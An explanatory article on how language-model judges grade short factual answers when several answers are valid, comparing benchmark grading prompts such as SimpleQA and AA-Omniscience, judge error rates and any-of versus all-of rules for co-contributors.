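# Grading factual answers with a language model when several answers are valid

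## How does a language model grade a factual answer, and why can several answers be right?

Developers test a language model's knowledge by asking it short factual questions and counting how many it answers correctly. A benchmark is a fixed set of such questions, each with a *reference answer*, which is the answer or list of answers that the benchmark supplies as correct. Because models reply in free text, a second language model, the *judge*, now usually checks whether a reply agrees with the reference answer. The judge reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, then returns a verdict. The *grading prompt* consists of the written instructions and examples that the judge receives.

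Grading against a reference answer works well when a question has one correct answer. It becomes difficult when a work has two creators and the reference names only one, or when reliable sources disagree about who deserves credit.

### From question to score

The writer Jerry Siegel and the artist Joe Shuster created Superman together. Suppose a benchmark asks "Who created Superman?", its reference answer is just "Jerry Siegel", and the model under test replies "Joe Shuster". A program copies the question, the reference answer and the reply into the grading prompt and sends the prompt to the judge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write this step as v = LLM(q, r, c), where q is the question, r the reference answer, c the candidate answer and v the verdict. The judge doesn't look anything up, so its only other source of facts is its own training, which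 can even lead it to override the reference answer.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 questions. A reply is graded "correct" if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it, "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, and "not attempted" if it neither fully contains the reference answer nor contradicts it. If the reference answer is "Jerry Siegel" and the reply is "Joe Shuster", a judge that treats the reference answer as the only correct one will count the different name as a contradiction and grade the reply "incorrect", so a true answer gets no credit.

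Even the complete answer, "Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster", could be marked incorrect under these definitions. One of SimpleQA's examples of an incorrect reply answers a question about a Dutch goalscorer with both the right player (Wout Weghorst) and a teammate who did not score the kind of goal asked about (Virgil van Dijk). A judge that sees only the reference answer can't tell whether an extra name is correct unless it already knows the facts.

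Accuracy is the share of all questions on which the judge accepts the reply. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the judge accepts 640 replies, accuracy is 64 percent. Rejecting the Superman answer lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to notice, but fifty questions about co-founders and joint inventors could lower it by up to five points.

Benchmarks once compared answers by string matching, in which a program accepts a reply only if its text equals an entry on the reference list. This method rejects right answers that are worded differently. In a test described in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), it rejected 42 percent of the right answers. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) observed that newer models made the problem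 worse by giving longer answers. A language model judge, by contrast, can pick the name out of a sentence.

A benchmark can fix the Superman verdict by changing the grading prompt. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), the prompt includes the reference answer and a list of other acceptable answers, each of which counts as a full answer. With Shuster on that list, the verdict becomes "correct". The other fix is to add a *co-contributor instruction*, which has the judge accept a *co-contributor* (a person or body that shares the role asked about) whom the reference answer does not name.

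A list of accepted answers helps only with the answers someone thought to include. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses the majority verdict of three judges from three companies, under a strict prompt that allows differences in capitalization, hyphenation and spacing but not synonyms. During development, many models consistently gave the same unlisted synonym, which showed the team that some reference lists lacked valid answers. Adding judges does not solve this problem, because they all use the same incomplete list.

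### Why more than one answer can be valid

Some replies differ from the reference answer only in wording. "B. R. Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" refer to the same man, so a judge should accept either. But when a question asks for one particular form of a name, the other forms are wrong. *What's in a Name?* (2021), a study of adding alternative names to lists of reference answers, includes a case where the expected answer was "the people's club" and the added name was the club's ordinary one, Everton.

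Replies can also differ in level of detail. Kamalloo and colleagues count both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" as valid answers to when the United States added the fiftieth star to its flag. Quiz contests are stricter about vagueness. *PEDANTS* (2024) adapts contest rules for grading models, and under those rules "Europe" is a wrong answer to "Where is the Eiffel Tower located?" if the reference answer is "France", but a correct one if the reference answer is "Europe". SimpleQA's question writers tried to avoid this problem by asking "what year" or "what date" instead of "when".

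Other questions have a true answer that involves several names. "What are the names of Barack Obama's children?" requires every name, and SimpleQA's grading prompt lists the reply "Malia" alone as incorrect. This is an *all-of rule*, which accepts only the complete set. "Who created Superman?" is arguably different, because Siegel and Shuster each hold the role and the question does not specify how many names to give. An *any-of rule* accepts a reply that names one or more true contributors and nobody else, so "Joe Shuster" passes. An all-of rule would reject that reply, but it would also reject "Jerry Siegel", which is the benchmark's own reference answer.

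Even with a complete reference answer, the judge may not know whether a reply must give every name or just one. "Malia and Sasha" and "Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster" have the same form, so the judge can't tell from the form whether one name is enough. *What's in a Name?* gives an example involving the song "Tell Me Something Good". The reference answer was "Rufus and Chaka Khan", and the model answered "Rufus". This is a *partial attribution*, a reply that names only some of the contributors asked for or mixes true and false ones. The study checked samples of answers whose grades changed from wrong to right when it used longer lists of accepted answers. Almost all of them were correct, and the study gave "Rufus" as an example of the rare exceptions.

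The valid answers to an ambiguous question belong to different readings of it. The capital of Georgia is Tbilisi if the questioner means the country, or Atlanta if they mean the US state. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable test: a question is ambiguous if it has valid answers that cannot all be true under a single interpretation. "Where is the Colosseum?" is unambiguous because Rome, Italy and Europe are all true at once. The Superman question is also unambiguous because Siegel and Shuster created the character together, so asking the user to clarify would be pointless.

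A *disputed attribution* is a credit on which reliable sources disagree. If one reputable history of comics credited Superman to Siegel alone and another credited Siegel and Shuster, a judge working from the first book would reject the second book's answer. Sources also disagree about other facts. Wei and colleagues found that history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Unlike the names of two co-creators, these dates can't both be right, so a judge that accepts both accepts at least one false answer.

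Finally, some facts change. The answer to "Who is Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*?" changes every few seasons, so SimpleQA required its question writers to name the season. Otherwise, a reply that is correct when the model gives it can be marked wrong because the reference answer is two years old.

Kamalloo and colleagues give a rough idea of how often these cases occur. Among 1,490 answers by twelve systems to 301 questions, they found 493 that people accepted and exact string matching rejected. About half of these gave the reference answer in other words. Another 20.6 percent involved list-style questions, 15 percent differed in level of detail, and 14 percent involved ambiguous questions or faulty reference answers. The study has no separate category for co-contributors, so it is hard to say how common the Superman case is. People also find these questions hard to grade. The two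 human graders disagreed on 202 of the 1,490 answers, mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date.

Careful question writing reduces the problem without removing it. SimpleQA admitted only questions with a single, indisputable answer, and a second person had to arrive at the same answer independently. When a third person then answered 1,000 of the questions, 2.8 percent turned out to have real faults. The most common were ambiguous wording, contradictory sources and more than one correct answer, as with the year in which the Pacific National Exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce (both 2014 and 2015). Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, later cut the benchmark down to 1,000 questions. One step removed ambiguous non-numeric questions and those whose sources pointed to more than one answer, which reduced the set by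 8.3 percent, from 1,218 questions to 1,117. This figure may be higher partly because their earlier filtering favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and a correct answer is marked wrong when the reference answer is bad.

The 1,000-question check also found errors by the judge. It had rejected 56 of the third person's answers, but 15 of those were right. The team inspected only the rejected answers, so this check could not have found wrong answers that the judge accepted.

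### Measuring the judge's errors

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by having people grade the same answers and treating their verdicts as correct. The *false rejection* rate is the share of right answers that the judge marks wrong, and the *false acceptance* rate is the share of wrong answers that it marks right. Percent agreement is the share of all answers on which the judge and the people give the same verdict.

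Here is an invented example with 100 answers, in which the judge works from reference answers that leave out co-contributors.

| | Humans: right | Humans: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The false rejection rate is 10/80, or 12.5 percent. The false acceptance rate is 0/20, or zero. The judge and the humans agree on 70 + 20 = 90 of the 100 answers, so percent agreement is 90.

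Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. Two graders who each accept most answers will often agree even if neither looks at the question. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models applying one label had high agreement only because all three nearly always answered "false", and kappa was low. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, humans accept 80 percent of answers and the judge accepts 70 percent, so by chance both would accept 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 of them and both would reject 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. That makes pₑ = 0.62 and κ = (0.90 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.74. On a common scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement.

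Despite 90 percent agreement with the humans and a substantial kappa, the judge's grades put the tested model's accuracy at 70 percent when it is actually 80. All ten errors are false rejections, with no false acceptances to offset them. A judge that made five of each on the same answers would also agree with the humans 90 percent of the time, and its grades would give the correct accuracy of 80 percent. Yet its kappa would be 0.69, lower than the first judge's.

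Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, prefer Scott's pi to kappa, a related measure. Kappa's allowance for chance absorbs part of the difference between two graders' overall acceptance rates, which evaluators want to detect. In their tests on trivia questions, pi separated good judges from poor ones much better than percent agreement did, and some judges with high agreement still gave scores 10 to 20 points away from the human ones. But pi doesn't fix the problem in the invented example, where it is 0.73 for the one-sided judge and 0.69 for the balanced one. None of these agreement measures shows the direction of the errors.

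Real judges produce tables much like the invented one. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on answers about South Korean fire-safety rules. The verdicts agreed on 88.3 percent of answers. False rejections made up 10.8 percent of all answers and false acceptances 0.9 percent, so the judge accepted 62.1 percent of answers, while humans accepted 72.0 percent. Kappa, worked out from their figures, is again 0.74. The judge often penalised a reply for giving more detail than a short official reference answer. Feng and colleagues also found more false rejections than false acceptances with short factual questions. On 624 answers, a judge that had only the reference answers made 66 false rejections and 5 false acceptances, mostly where the reference lists were incomplete.

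Judges with the same level of agreement can also err in the opposite direction, by accepting wrong answers. *BLUEX v2* (2026) grades answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against a rubric. Its judge agreed with two human reviewers on 89.5 and 87.0 percent of items, and most of its errors were false acceptances. An agreement rate of 88 percent alone therefore does not indicate whether a judge's scores are too high or too low.

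The two error rates do give the direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the relation, which in the terms used here is:

measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − true accuracy) × false acceptance rate

For the one-sided judge, this gives 0.80 × 0.875 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.70. When a judge makes both kinds of error, the bias depends on the tested model's true accuracy. With a false acceptance rate of 30 percent and a false rejection rate of 10 percent, the measured accuracy is too high for every model whose true accuracy is below 75 percent and too low for every model above it. Anyone who knows both rates can solve the equation for the true accuracy, which for the one-sided judge is 0.70/0.875 = 0.80.

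The correction is accurate only to the extent that the rates measured on the answers people checked also hold for the answers under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to report both rates (it uses their complements) and to justify any calibration they share across models. The Superman question shows how the rates can differ between models. Suppose two models both know that Siegel and Shuster created the character, but one replies "Jerry Siegel" and the other "Joe Shuster". If the reference answer names only Siegel, a judge that sticks to it never falsely rejects the first model on this question and always falsely rejects the second.

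## What do the grading prompts in use tell the judge?

Several grading prompts for short factual answers copy the one OpenAI published with SimpleQA in 2024. Neither that prompt nor the later copies mention co-contributors. A judge grading the Superman question therefore has to reason from rules and examples meant for other cases, and some of these conflict.

### The SimpleQA template

Wei and colleagues' prompt lists example replies to one question, "What are the names of Barack Obama's children?" The replies are in three groups, one for each grade, with brief reasons after each group. The prompt also contains notes on special cases, which cover numbers, misspelled names, reference answers that contain more than the question asks for, and details that a reply can omit because the question makes them obvious. For example, "San Francisco" is enough when the reference answer is "San Francisco,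 California". The judge replies with a single letter for the grade.

The examples in SimpleQA's grading prompt don't always match the reasons it gives for them. The prompt lists the bare reply "Malia." as incorrect, on the grounds that incorrect replies contain a statement that contradicts the reference answer. But Malia is one of Obama's daughters, so the reply contradicts the reference only if the judge takes it to mean that she is the only one. The prompt lists another reply, which names Malia and admits to not knowing the other daughter, as "not attempted". Neither reply adds to accuracy, but only the bare "Malia." lowers SimpleQA's other measure, the share of attempted questions that the model gets right.

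*SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reuses almost all of this template for a benchmark of questions on which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. It drops the notes on numbers and misspelled names and adds a rule against replies that contradict themselves. For SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues kept the Obama question and lengthened the prompt from 963 words to 1,124, mostly to deal with hedging, extra information and numbers.

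*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) changes more of SimpleQA's prompt. The benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on professional and academic subjects. Its prompt keeps most of SimpleQA's notes but replaces the Obama replies with seven new examples. It also adds a fourth grade, "partial answer", for a reply that is accurate and nearly complete but not at the right level of detail. Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 1.1, and its formula for the hallucination rate still counts partial answers separately. The grades also affect the company's overall ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that combines nine evaluations, and AA-Omniscience makes up 15 percent of the index, according to a breakdown by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka.

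All four teams asked question writers for questions with a single correct answer, which probably explains why none of the teams wrote a rule for shared credit. The judge needs such a rule only because some of the questions have more than one correct answer anyway.

### Extra information

SimpleQA's prompt accepts a reply that gives the full names and dates of birth of Barack Obama's daughters, although the reference answer has only their everyday names. It rejects "Malia, Sasha, and Susan". Extra details are therefore acceptable if they are true, but a false name makes the whole reply incorrect. This rule is easy to apply to a famous family, but if the reference answer names only Siegel as Superman's creator, the judge needs its own knowledge to recognize that a reply adding Shuster is also correct.

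The original judge had trouble with long replies even when the question asked for only one name. To find its weak points, Haas and colleagues had it grade the same replies ten times at a high temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random), then read the replies on which the ten verdicts disagreed most. One of these replies answered a question about who governed the Indian state of Assam between two dates in 1949. It correctly named Sri Prakasa and added that he stayed in office until 1950. The revised prompt has the judge consider only the part of a reply that directly answers the question, and ignore the rest unless it contradicts the reference answer.

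This helps when a reply mentions a co-creator in passing. If a model answers "Jerry Siegel created Superman" and adds in the next sentence that Joe Shuster drew the character, the direct answer is Siegel and the judge can ignore the rest. The reply "Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster" is harder to grade because both names are part of the direct answer, and the revised prompt still lists the reply with Susan as incorrect.

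In AA-Omniscience, extra detail can lower a reply's grade. The prompt defines partial answers to include replies with more detail than the reference answer, and one example grades "28.1 million" as partial when the reference answer is 28. But the note on numbers grades "100.2 million" as correct when the reference answer is "100 million", and another example accepts an acronym with its expansion when the reference answer has only the acronym. A judge would grade "Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster" as partial if it followed the definition, but as correct if it followed the acronym example. A partial grade neither earns nor loses a point in the benchmark's index.

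How much this matters depends on what text the judge is given. Jackson and colleagues instruct the models under test to give only the answer. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, a program extracts the short text after the word "Answer" and passes only that to the judge. The judge's prompt allows extra details that don't change or contradict the answer.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) uses a judge to grade whole conversational replies, and its prompt is the most lenient of the group. The prompt tells the judge to act as a teacher marking a quiz and supplies a known wrong answer alongside the correct one. The judge should accept a reply if any part of it agrees with the correct answer, and reject it only if it agrees with the supplied wrong answer or directly contradicts the correct one. One model,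 asked in which North African country Yves Saint Laurent was born, replied that he was born in Oran, Algeria, and that his family moved to France when he was six months old. The country is right, so the reply passes under this prompt even if the claim about the move is false.

### Hedged answers

In SimpleQA, a reply can express doubt and still be graded correct, as long as it contains the full reference answer and nothing false. For example, "Most people would say Malia and Sasha", followed by an admission of uncertainty, is correct. But the prompt includes a reply that lists several guesses (Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia) and grades it incorrect, even though one of the guesses is right.

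Under the SimpleQA Verified prompt, the judge grades the same list of guesses as "not attempted". If a reply mentions several candidates but eventually commits to one, the judge grades that one. Haas and colleagues wanted to make sure that a model gains nothing by listing possible answers in the hope that one is right. The original SimpleQA rule discourages this more, because it counts the list as incorrect, which lowers the share of attempted questions answered correctly. But Haas and colleagues found in testing that judges applied that rule unevenly.

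Two of the studies that wrote their own prompts treat lists of answers in opposite ways. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* counts a reply as incorrect if it gives several possible answers for the same target without choosing one. Ibrahim and colleagues would accept that reply as long as part of it is right. Under their wording, a model could pass by naming as many comic-book writers as it could, although a judge might treat such a list as contradicting the correct answer.

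All of these rules assume that at most one candidate can be right, which isn't true when people share credit. "Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster" is one answer that contains two names, just as "Malia and Sasha" is. But a judge whose reference answer lists only "Jerry Siegel" could mistake it for a failure to choose between two candidates. "Jerry Siegel or Joe Shuster" is odder, because the model hedges between two names when either alone would have been correct.

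Of these hedging examples, only the one in AA-Omniscience is about who deserves credit for something. The question asks who originally proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology, and the reference answer is Carl Ginet. The reply says the model doesn't know who proposed it, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The prompt grades this as "not attempted" because the reply says the model doesn't know. The example covers uncertainty about which of two people deserves the credit, so it doesn't help the judge with cases where two people did the work together.

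SEALQA's rule against self-contradiction could also lead the judge to reject a true answer about shared credit. The rule's example of a contradiction is a reply that gives a total of eight basketball players and then lists seven or nine. A model that first says "Joe Shuster created Superman" and later credits "Siegel and Shuster" has made two compatible statements, but the second looks a lot like a change of answer.

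### When the reply names one of several people

Suppose the reference answer is complete, "Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster", and the reply is "Joe Shuster". Two examples in SimpleQA's prompt seem to apply, and they lead to different grades.

In one example, the reference answer has two names, and the reply, "Malia," gives only one of them and is graded incorrect. The other example comes from the note on reference answers that contain more than the question asks for. The question is which episode of *Grey's Anatomy* shows Derek and Meredith's legal wedding, and the reference answer is "Season 7, Episode 20: White Wedding". The prompt accepts either the number or the title.

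It makes sense to grade these examples differently, because either the number or the title is enough to identify the episode, while Malia and Sasha are two people and the question has "names" in the plural. But the prompt doesn't explain this. Its only instruction is that the reply needs to contain the information that is in the question, so the judge has to work out how much the question requires. "Joe Shuster" fails like "Malia" if the judge reads "Who created Superman?" as a request for every creator, but passes like "White Wedding" if the judge reads it as a request for any creator, since Siegel's name is then surplus information. SimpleQA Verified has the same problem because it keeps both examples.

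The AA-Omniscience prompt keeps the wedding example and drops the one about Obama's daughters, which should favour accepting a single name. However, in another example, about the version of a software library that introduced a feature, the reply "1.5" is graded incorrect against the reference answer "1.5.0" because it is "correct but incomplete". That example may not extend to people, since a separate note requires version numbers to match exactly. The prompt also allows a partial grade, but it is unclear whether one name from a two-person credit is "nearly complete". A judge could therefore defend grading "Joe Shuster" as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

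Under Ibrahim and colleagues' prompt, a reply that gives one of the two correct names counts as correct, because it contains part of the correct answer. This resembles an any-of rule but is looser, because an any-of rule rejects replies that add a false name. The reply "Jerry Siegel and Bob Kane" (Kane co-created Batman) partly agrees with the reference answer and arguably also contradicts it. The prompt has no rule for which condition takes priority.

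### When the reply names someone the reference leaves out

The case is harder for the model when the reference answer is only "Jerry Siegel" and the reply is "Joe Shuster". In SimpleQA and the two benchmarks that stay closest to it, the reply can't be correct because it doesn't contain the reference answer, but it isn't obvious which other grade applies. "Shuster created Superman" and "Siegel created Superman" are both true, so strictly speaking the reply doesn't contradict the reference answer. A reply that neither contains nor contradicts the reference answer is "not attempted", which would be a strange grade for a confident answer. AA-Omniscience avoids this problem because it defines incorrect to include any reply that "differs in meaning" from the reference answer, and it reserves "not attempted" for models that decline to answer, say they don't know or ask for more context.

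The quiz-teacher prompt has the same gap. No part of "Joe Shuster" agrees with "Jerry Siegel", so the rule for accepting the reply doesn't apply. But if the supplied wrong answer is someone else and the judge sees no contradiction, neither ground for rejecting the reply applies.

One solution is to put more into the reference answer, as *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* does with its list of acceptable answers. The list holds aliases, which are normally other names for the same person or thing, so somebody would have to add Shuster deliberately. Even then, if "Jerry Siegel" and "Joe Shuster" each count as a full answer, a judge following the prompt might penalise a reply that names both, which is the best answer, because it could look like a failure to choose between them.

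Haas and colleagues did something similar for numbers. SimpleQA's prompt required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer, so 124,000 matches "120k" and 113,000 doesn't. But the same prompt accepts "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres, which breaks the rule. The revised prompt drops this rule and relies on a range inside each numeric reference answer, such as 8,199 to 8,365 for a count of 8,282 United Nations volunteers. Counts of up to 50 usually have to match exactly, medium-sized quantities get a margin of about 1 percent, and very large ones about 5 percent. The people who prepare the benchmark set these limits in advance, so every judge applies the same ones. A list of accepted creators would likewise settle in advance which names count as correct, but for non-numeric answers the team removed the doubtful questions instead.

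The other solution is to let the judge use information from its training. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compares models' answers to the same questions asked singly and in groups of five. Under its prompt for single questions, the judge must decide whether the reply conveys the same information as the reference answer "or provides an equally valid factual answer". This is the closest of these prompts to a co-contributor instruction.

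The team developed its rules step by step on 50 samples. One rule covers replies that are more specific or more general than the reference answer. "Labrador Retriever dog" can match "Dog", and a more general reply can pass if it still answers the question accurately and keeps the core fact. The rule doesn't help with Siegel and Shuster, because neither name is a more specific version of the other.

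The "World Knowledge Override" rule, which the judge should use sparingly, lets a reply pass despite disagreeing with the reference answer if the reply is true, widely accepted and commonly known, and answers the question directly. The reply must also not introduce ambiguity and, when the question demands something specific, must be at least as good as the reference answer. The judge must apply the same test to partly correct replies.

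"Joe Shuster" should pass because he is famous and his claim to the title is as good as Siegel's. An answer naming a co-inventor of a minor surgical instrument probably wouldn't, because the rule excludes any "niche, controversial, or overly obscure fact". The exception therefore protects true answers about well-known works but gives little protection to those about obscure works, whose reference answers are less likely to have had many knowledgeable readers.

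The prompt does not fully settle the score even for Shuster. It allows a score of 1 if any of its conditions for acceptance holds, and 0 if any of its conditions for rejection holds. One condition for rejection is that the reply "conveys a different meaning" from the reference answer, and only the condition about contradictions makes an exception for world knowledge. The worked example also fits poorly with the rule it illustrates, because the rule excludes controversial facts and the invention of the telephone is a well-known dispute. The question asks for the telephone's primary inventor, the reference answer is Alexander Graham Bell, and the reply says that Antonio Meucci conceived the telephone first. Under the prompt, this reply scores 1 if the judge's knowledge strongly supports Meucci.

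### The Superman question under each prompt

The reference answer is "Jerry Siegel" throughout the table, and no list of alternatives includes Shuster unless noted in the cell. "Open" means that the prompt's wording does not determine the verdict. The last row's prompt uses scores of 1 and 0, which the table shows as correct and incorrect.

| Prompt | "Joe Shuster" | "Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster" | "Jerry Siegel or Joe Shuster, I don't know which" |
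|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA and SEALQA: Wei and colleagues, Pham and colleagues | Open: incorrect or not attempted | Open: correct if Shuster is a true detail, incorrect if he is another "Susan" | Incorrect |
| SimpleQA Verified: Haas and colleagues | Open: incorrect or not attempted | Open: correct if Shuster is extra information, incorrect if he is another "Susan" | Not attempted |
| AA-Omniscience: Jackson and colleagues | Incorrect | Open: correct or partial | Not attempted |
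| *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* | Incorrect, or correct if the list includes Shuster | Open: correct if Shuster is an extra detail, incorrect if the names are two rival answers | Incorrect |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Open: no rule clearly applies | Correct | Correct |
| Obaid ul Islam and colleagues | Open: probably correct, through the world-knowledge exception | Open: probably correct, through the same exception | Incorrect |

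## When should naming one of several contributors count as correct?

Steve Jobs, Steve Wozniak and Ronald Wayne founded Apple. If a model answers the benchmark question "Who founded Apple?" with "Steve Wozniak", the answer is true, but whether it is complete depends on how many names the question requires. Linguists and philosophers have long studied this problem.

### What the question calls for

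A *mention-all* reading of a question requires every true item, while a *mention-some* reading requires only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Questions* (Cross and Roelofsen, revised 2026) illustrates both with "What is in the closet?" In a handbook chapter also titled *Questions*, Groenendijk and Stokhof (1997) imagine a tourist who asks where she can buy an Italian newspaper and needs only one shop. Someone setting up a distribution network for foreign newspapers could ask the same question and need a full list of shops.

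Sometimes the wording settles how many names an answer needs. "Name a founder of Apple" calls for one name, and "Name two founders" calls for two, which Groenendijk and Stokhof would call a mention-*n* reading. The plural in "Who were the founders of Apple?" points to the full list. *Mention-some readings of questions* (2019) argues that a plural has this effect, making a single item insufficient, even in questions with "can", which otherwise accept partial answers easily.

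"Who founded Apple?" is harder because "who" can stand for one person or several. Many theories treat mention-all as the default, so a complete answer must name every founder. *Relativized Exhaustivity* (Xiang, 2021) derives mention-some readings, where one name is enough, from the grammar of questions with "can". If those readings required a word like "can", "Wozniak" would be an incomplete answer. But "Who has a light?" contains no "can", and people usually answer it by naming one person.

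That counterexample appears in Moyer and Syrett (2018), *Contextual, Lexical and Structural Factors Licensing Mention-Some Embedded Questions*, whose experiments are close to what a benchmark does. The experiments tested when people would say that somebody *knows* the answer. In one story, four places serve cappuccinos, Mary names one of them, and Jane reports that Mary knows where to find cappuccinos. Participants then decided whether Jane was right. For sentences with a full clause, like "Mary knows who came to the party", they accepted incomplete answers about 65 percent of the time. That figure also includes sentences with "predict", and most of the rejections were for sentences with "know". Participants also accepted incomplete answers less often with "who" than with "where".

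A second experiment varied the stakes. Participants favoured complete answers more when inspectors were tracing contaminated oysters than when a newcomer wanted a good café. They also preferred a single answer from the top of a ranking to one from the bottom, which suggests that "Steve Jobs" might satisfy people more than "Ronald Wayne" would.

The inspectors and the newcomer have reasons for asking, but whoever writes a benchmark question already knows the answer. The philosopher John Searle, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites on this point, called such questions exam questions, which request a display of knowledge instead of information. *Exhaustivity in single bare wh-questions* (Fekete, Schulz and Ruigendijk, 2018) used an exam-like setting. In the study, 134 German speakers looked at pictures of three people doing the same thing, such as fishing. A teacher asked who was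 fishing, a pupil answered, and the participants rated the answer from 1 to 6. Complete answers averaged 5.9, and answers that named two of the three people averaged 4.1. When the teacher instead said "Name the people who are fishing", the incomplete answers averaged 3.7.

These participants thought an incomplete answer was worse than a complete one but far from worthless. A judge that can only mark answers right or wrong can't reflect that view, and fractional credit is one way to do so. The pupil could see all three people in the picture, so leaving one out looked careless, whereas a model answering from memory may not know the third name.

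In conversation, people mostly don't expect several answers. Moyer and Degen (2021), in *Who thinks wh-questions are exhaustive?*, took 995 questions from a corpus of spoken English and had participants rate whether the speaker wanted to know "a", "the" or "every" answer. Participants favored "the" by a wide margin. For "who" questions, Moyer and Degen found no clear preference between "a" and "every", but the corpus had only about 55 such questions.

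None of this evidence shows that "Who founded Apple?" has one correct reading, so benchmark developers must choose a rule and give it to the judge.

### The two rules

Let G be the set of people who held the role, and let A be the set of names asserted in the reply for that role.

- Any-of rule: A is not empty, and A ⊆ G (every name in A is also in G).
- All-of rule: A = G.

For Superman, G is {Siegel, Shuster}. A excludes any name the reply gives for another role. The reply "Jerry Siegel created Superman and Harry Donenfeld published it" names only Siegel as creator, so Donenfeld's name doesn't count against it under the any-of rule.

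*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020) scored models on Natural Questions under both kinds of rule. Under the usual rule, the model gives one answer, which is correct if it matches any annotator's answer. "Ringo Starr" is therefore a correct answer to "Who are the members of the Beatles?", which has four answers in the benchmark. Under the stricter rule, the model has to give every answer on at least one annotator's list, so naming only Starr is incorrect.

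The any-of rule accepts one true name but rejects a reply that adds a false one. An example from the philosopher B. R. George, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, supports this. Janna and Rupert both know that a shop called Newstopia sells Italian newspapers, but Rupert also wrongly believes that PaperWorld sells them. George argues that Janna can count as knowing where to buy an Italian newspaper while Rupert does not, even though naming one shop would answer the question. Groenendijk and Stokhof make a similar point about complete lists. If Mary and Suzy are coming to dinner and John thinks that Mary, Suzy and Bill are coming, John doesn't know who is coming.

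In practice the judge has only the reference answer. Call its set of names R, and suppose that R is {Siegel}. A judge that puts R in place of G accepts {Siegel} and nothing else, whichever rule it follows, because a set with one member has only one non-empty subset. The two rules therefore give identical verdicts, but they produce different errors:

| Names the reply commits to | Any-of with the full set G | All-of with the full set G | Either rule with R = {Siegel} |
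|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |
| Shuster | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Siegel and Shuster | Correct | Correct | Incorrect |

Whichever rule the developers intended, the short reference answer causes the grader to wrongly reject a response that names both contributors. If they intended the any-of rule, it also causes a second false rejection. If they intended the all-of rule, it also causes the grader to wrongly accept a response that names only Siegel.

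Under the any-of rule, the number of correct answers that an incomplete reference list excludes grows quickly with the number of contributors. A role with n holders has 2ⁿ − 1 acceptable sets of names, but a reference answer that lists only k of the holders allows 2ᵏ − 1. For the Beatles, there are 15 acceptable sets, and leaving out one member cuts the number to 7, which excludes more than half of them. The share of actual replies rejected could be much smaller, since models don't give every combination equally often. If the list omits Ringo Starr, for example, that share depends on how often models mention him.

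### Closed and open instructions

A co-contributor instruction can repair this in two ways. A closed instruction relies on a reference answer that lists every accepted name. For the Superman question it could read:

> The reference answer lists everyone who held this role, Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster. They worked together, so naming one does not contradict the other. The reply is correct if it commits to at least one listed name, rather than offering a list of guesses, and gives no other name for the role.

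An open instruction leaves the reference answer as "Jerry Siegel" and has the judge decide who else qualifies:

> The reference answer may leave out people who shared the role. Accept an unlisted name if you are confident that this person held the same role in the same work. Financing, publishing or later contributing to the work is not enough. Mark the reply incorrect if any name it gives for the role is false, or if it only lists guesses.

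The table shows both applied to the Superman question. Harry Donenfeld's company published the first Superman story in 1938, and Wayne Boring was later one of the character's main artists.

| Reply | Closed instruction | Open instruction |
|---|---|---|
| "Joe Shuster" | Correct | Correct if the judge knows his role |
| "Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster" | Correct | Correct if the judge knows Shuster's role |
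| "Joe Shuster and Bob Kane" | Incorrect | Incorrect if the judge knows that Kane had no part in it |
| "Wayne Boring" | Incorrect | Incorrect if the judge separates drawing Superman from creating him |
| "Harry Donenfeld" | Incorrect | Incorrect, because publishing is not enough |
| "Bob Kane, Stan Lee, Joe Shuster, Will Eisner or Jack Kirby" | Incorrect | Incorrect |

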